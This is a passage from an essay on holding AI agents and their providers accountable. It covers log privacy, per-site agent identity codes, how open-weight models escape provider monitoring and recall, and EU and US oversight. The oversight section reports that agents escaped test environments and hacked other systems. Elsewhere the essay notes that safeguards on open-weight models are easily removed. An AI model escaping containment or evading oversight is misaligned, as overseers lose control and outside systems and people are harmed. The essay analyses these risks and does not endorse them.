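Longer retention puts privacy at risk. An agent's logs can contain a family's travel plans, a company's accounts and the names of a clinic's patients. Once logs exist, other people can obtain them. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case that didn't involve those users. Identity checks create a similar risk. That October, Discord said intruders might have taken images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support.

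A compromise would be to give each agent a code that works like a car's number plate. The agent provider would know which customer each code belongs to, and would reveal it only under a court order. The code would differ from one website to the next, so that shops couldn't combine their records to track a customer. Shambaugh would still have needed a court, but he would have known which company to name in the application. This only works if websites require the codes, because people who plan to cause harm won't use them voluntarily.

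### When the provider is out of the picture

Open-weight models weaken nearly all of these controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

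Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter commercially. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December it led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. On these figures, a firm that switched from Claude to Ergo would cut its bill by 90% but get more than twice as many failures (35% against 15%). A failed coding task doesn't necessarily harm anyone, but owners may well choose less reliable agents to save money.

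Running such a model at home is becoming practical too. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, fits on two Mac Studio desktop computers. At four bits per parameter, it needs about 408 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and would need 1.4 terabytes at the same precision. A two-person firm could run Muse Spark Open on its own computers but would probably rent computing capacity for Kimi K3.

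Most small firms will probably still rent, since that is cheaper than buying hardware that sits idle at night. All the open-weight traffic that Vercel and OpenRouter count passes through companies with customer accounts. A firm using an open-weight model may therefore still go through an intermediary, but the model changes which company that is and how easily the firm can leave it.

| How the firm runs its agent | Who can see the agent's requests | Who can cut it off | How a fix arrives |
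|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, straight from its provider | The provider | The provider | Mostly automatically |
| Closed model, through an agent provider | Both companies, though the model provider may not know the firm | Either company | Mostly automatically |
| Open-weight model, rented from a host | The host and any gateway | The host or gateway, until the firm moves to another | When the host installs it |
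| Open-weight model, on the firm's own computers | Only the firm | Only the firm | When the firm installs it |

A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it can read and filter requests, much as Anthropic does. A cloud company that only rents out processors generally sees how heavily they are used and who pays for them. If either company suspends a customer, the customer can run the same model through a competitor that afternoon. A customer refused by Anthropic can't get Claude elsewhere. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, which would make some renters easier to find but wouldn't cover US customers.

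If an agent runs on its user's own hardware, the only intermediaries left are the outside services it uses. A bank can close a fraudulent shop's account whichever model wrote the shop's website. Authorisation checks like the one the gym's booking system lacked become more useful as more agents run where model providers can't monitor them, because the checks work on every agent without identifying it.

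A developer can also limit an open-weight model's capabilities before release by filtering its training data. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Filtering also doesn't prevent accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong appointment, because the agent needs the same knowledge to delete the right one.

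The loss of a central view may matter most for accidents. If the 10,000 firms in the earlier example each ran their own copy of an open-weight model, there would still be 100 harms a day, but nobody could see them all together. If the developer heard about the fault, it could correct it in a new version, but it could not make anyone install that version. The firms could pool their reports, as airline pilots have done since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA. But pilots have professional training and a strong interest in avoiding crashes, whereas an owner whose agent has harmed a stranger may prefer to stay quiet.

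Most known users of open-weight models are respectable. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. According to The Record, the report says that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs regard this reliance as a security risk that would take years to undo, and want to keep the models out of federal contract work. Because they were arguing against Chinese technology, they had no reason to understate its popularity.

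Airbnb's use of a model from a developer in China matters little to a victim, because Airbnb is easy to find and can pay. Compensation is harder to get when a small deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machine, because there may be neither a deployer that can pay nor a provider the victim can pursue. None of the published figures shows how common this is, since gateways can't count usage that doesn't pass through them.

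### Who watches the providers

The abilities that let a provider protect strangers also give it a great deal of power over its customers. A provider that can read an agent's requests can learn which products its customers are building. It can also suspend customers who compete with it, and its contract usually lets it do so with little explanation. By Menlo's figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 95% of what businesses buy through APIs, so a small firm turned away by all three would lose access to most of the market.

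Market shares may not stay that lopsided. On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). One day on one gateway is weak evidence, but it suggests that customers who buy through gateways switch providers easily.

Open-weight models are the main protection against an unfair refusal. A travel agent whom every provider has wrongly banned can still rent Kimi or Ergo. Providers know that customers can leave, which probably restrains both their prices and their conduct. But a fraudster can rent the same models, and any rule that prevented this, such as a ban on powerful open-weight models, would also leave the travel agent without an alternative. That makes it more important for someone outside the companies to check how they use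 their power.

The EU has the strongest public powers over model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Providers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such experiments, so the investigations could be the first real test of the new powers.

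Those powers cover open-weight developers too, if they offer their models in the EU. But an order to withdraw a model such as Kimi wouldn't reach the copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

American oversight depends more on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The six companies don't include Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December, or any Chinese developer. It is too soon to know what the auditors will examine or whether they will publish anything.

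Both systems concentrate on severe dangers, such as large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The fault that deletes 100 records a day in 10,000 firms might never count as a serious incident, because each harm is so small. These arrangements also give the clinic no way to ask a provider which customer's agent deleted its list, and they give a wrongly suspended firm no independent appeal. An auditor could check both quite cheaply, by sampling a provider's suspensions and counting the mistakes, or by sending in complaints as an outsider and timing the response. The results would show whether providers protect people who aren't their customers, which is very hard to judge from the companies' reports about themselves.
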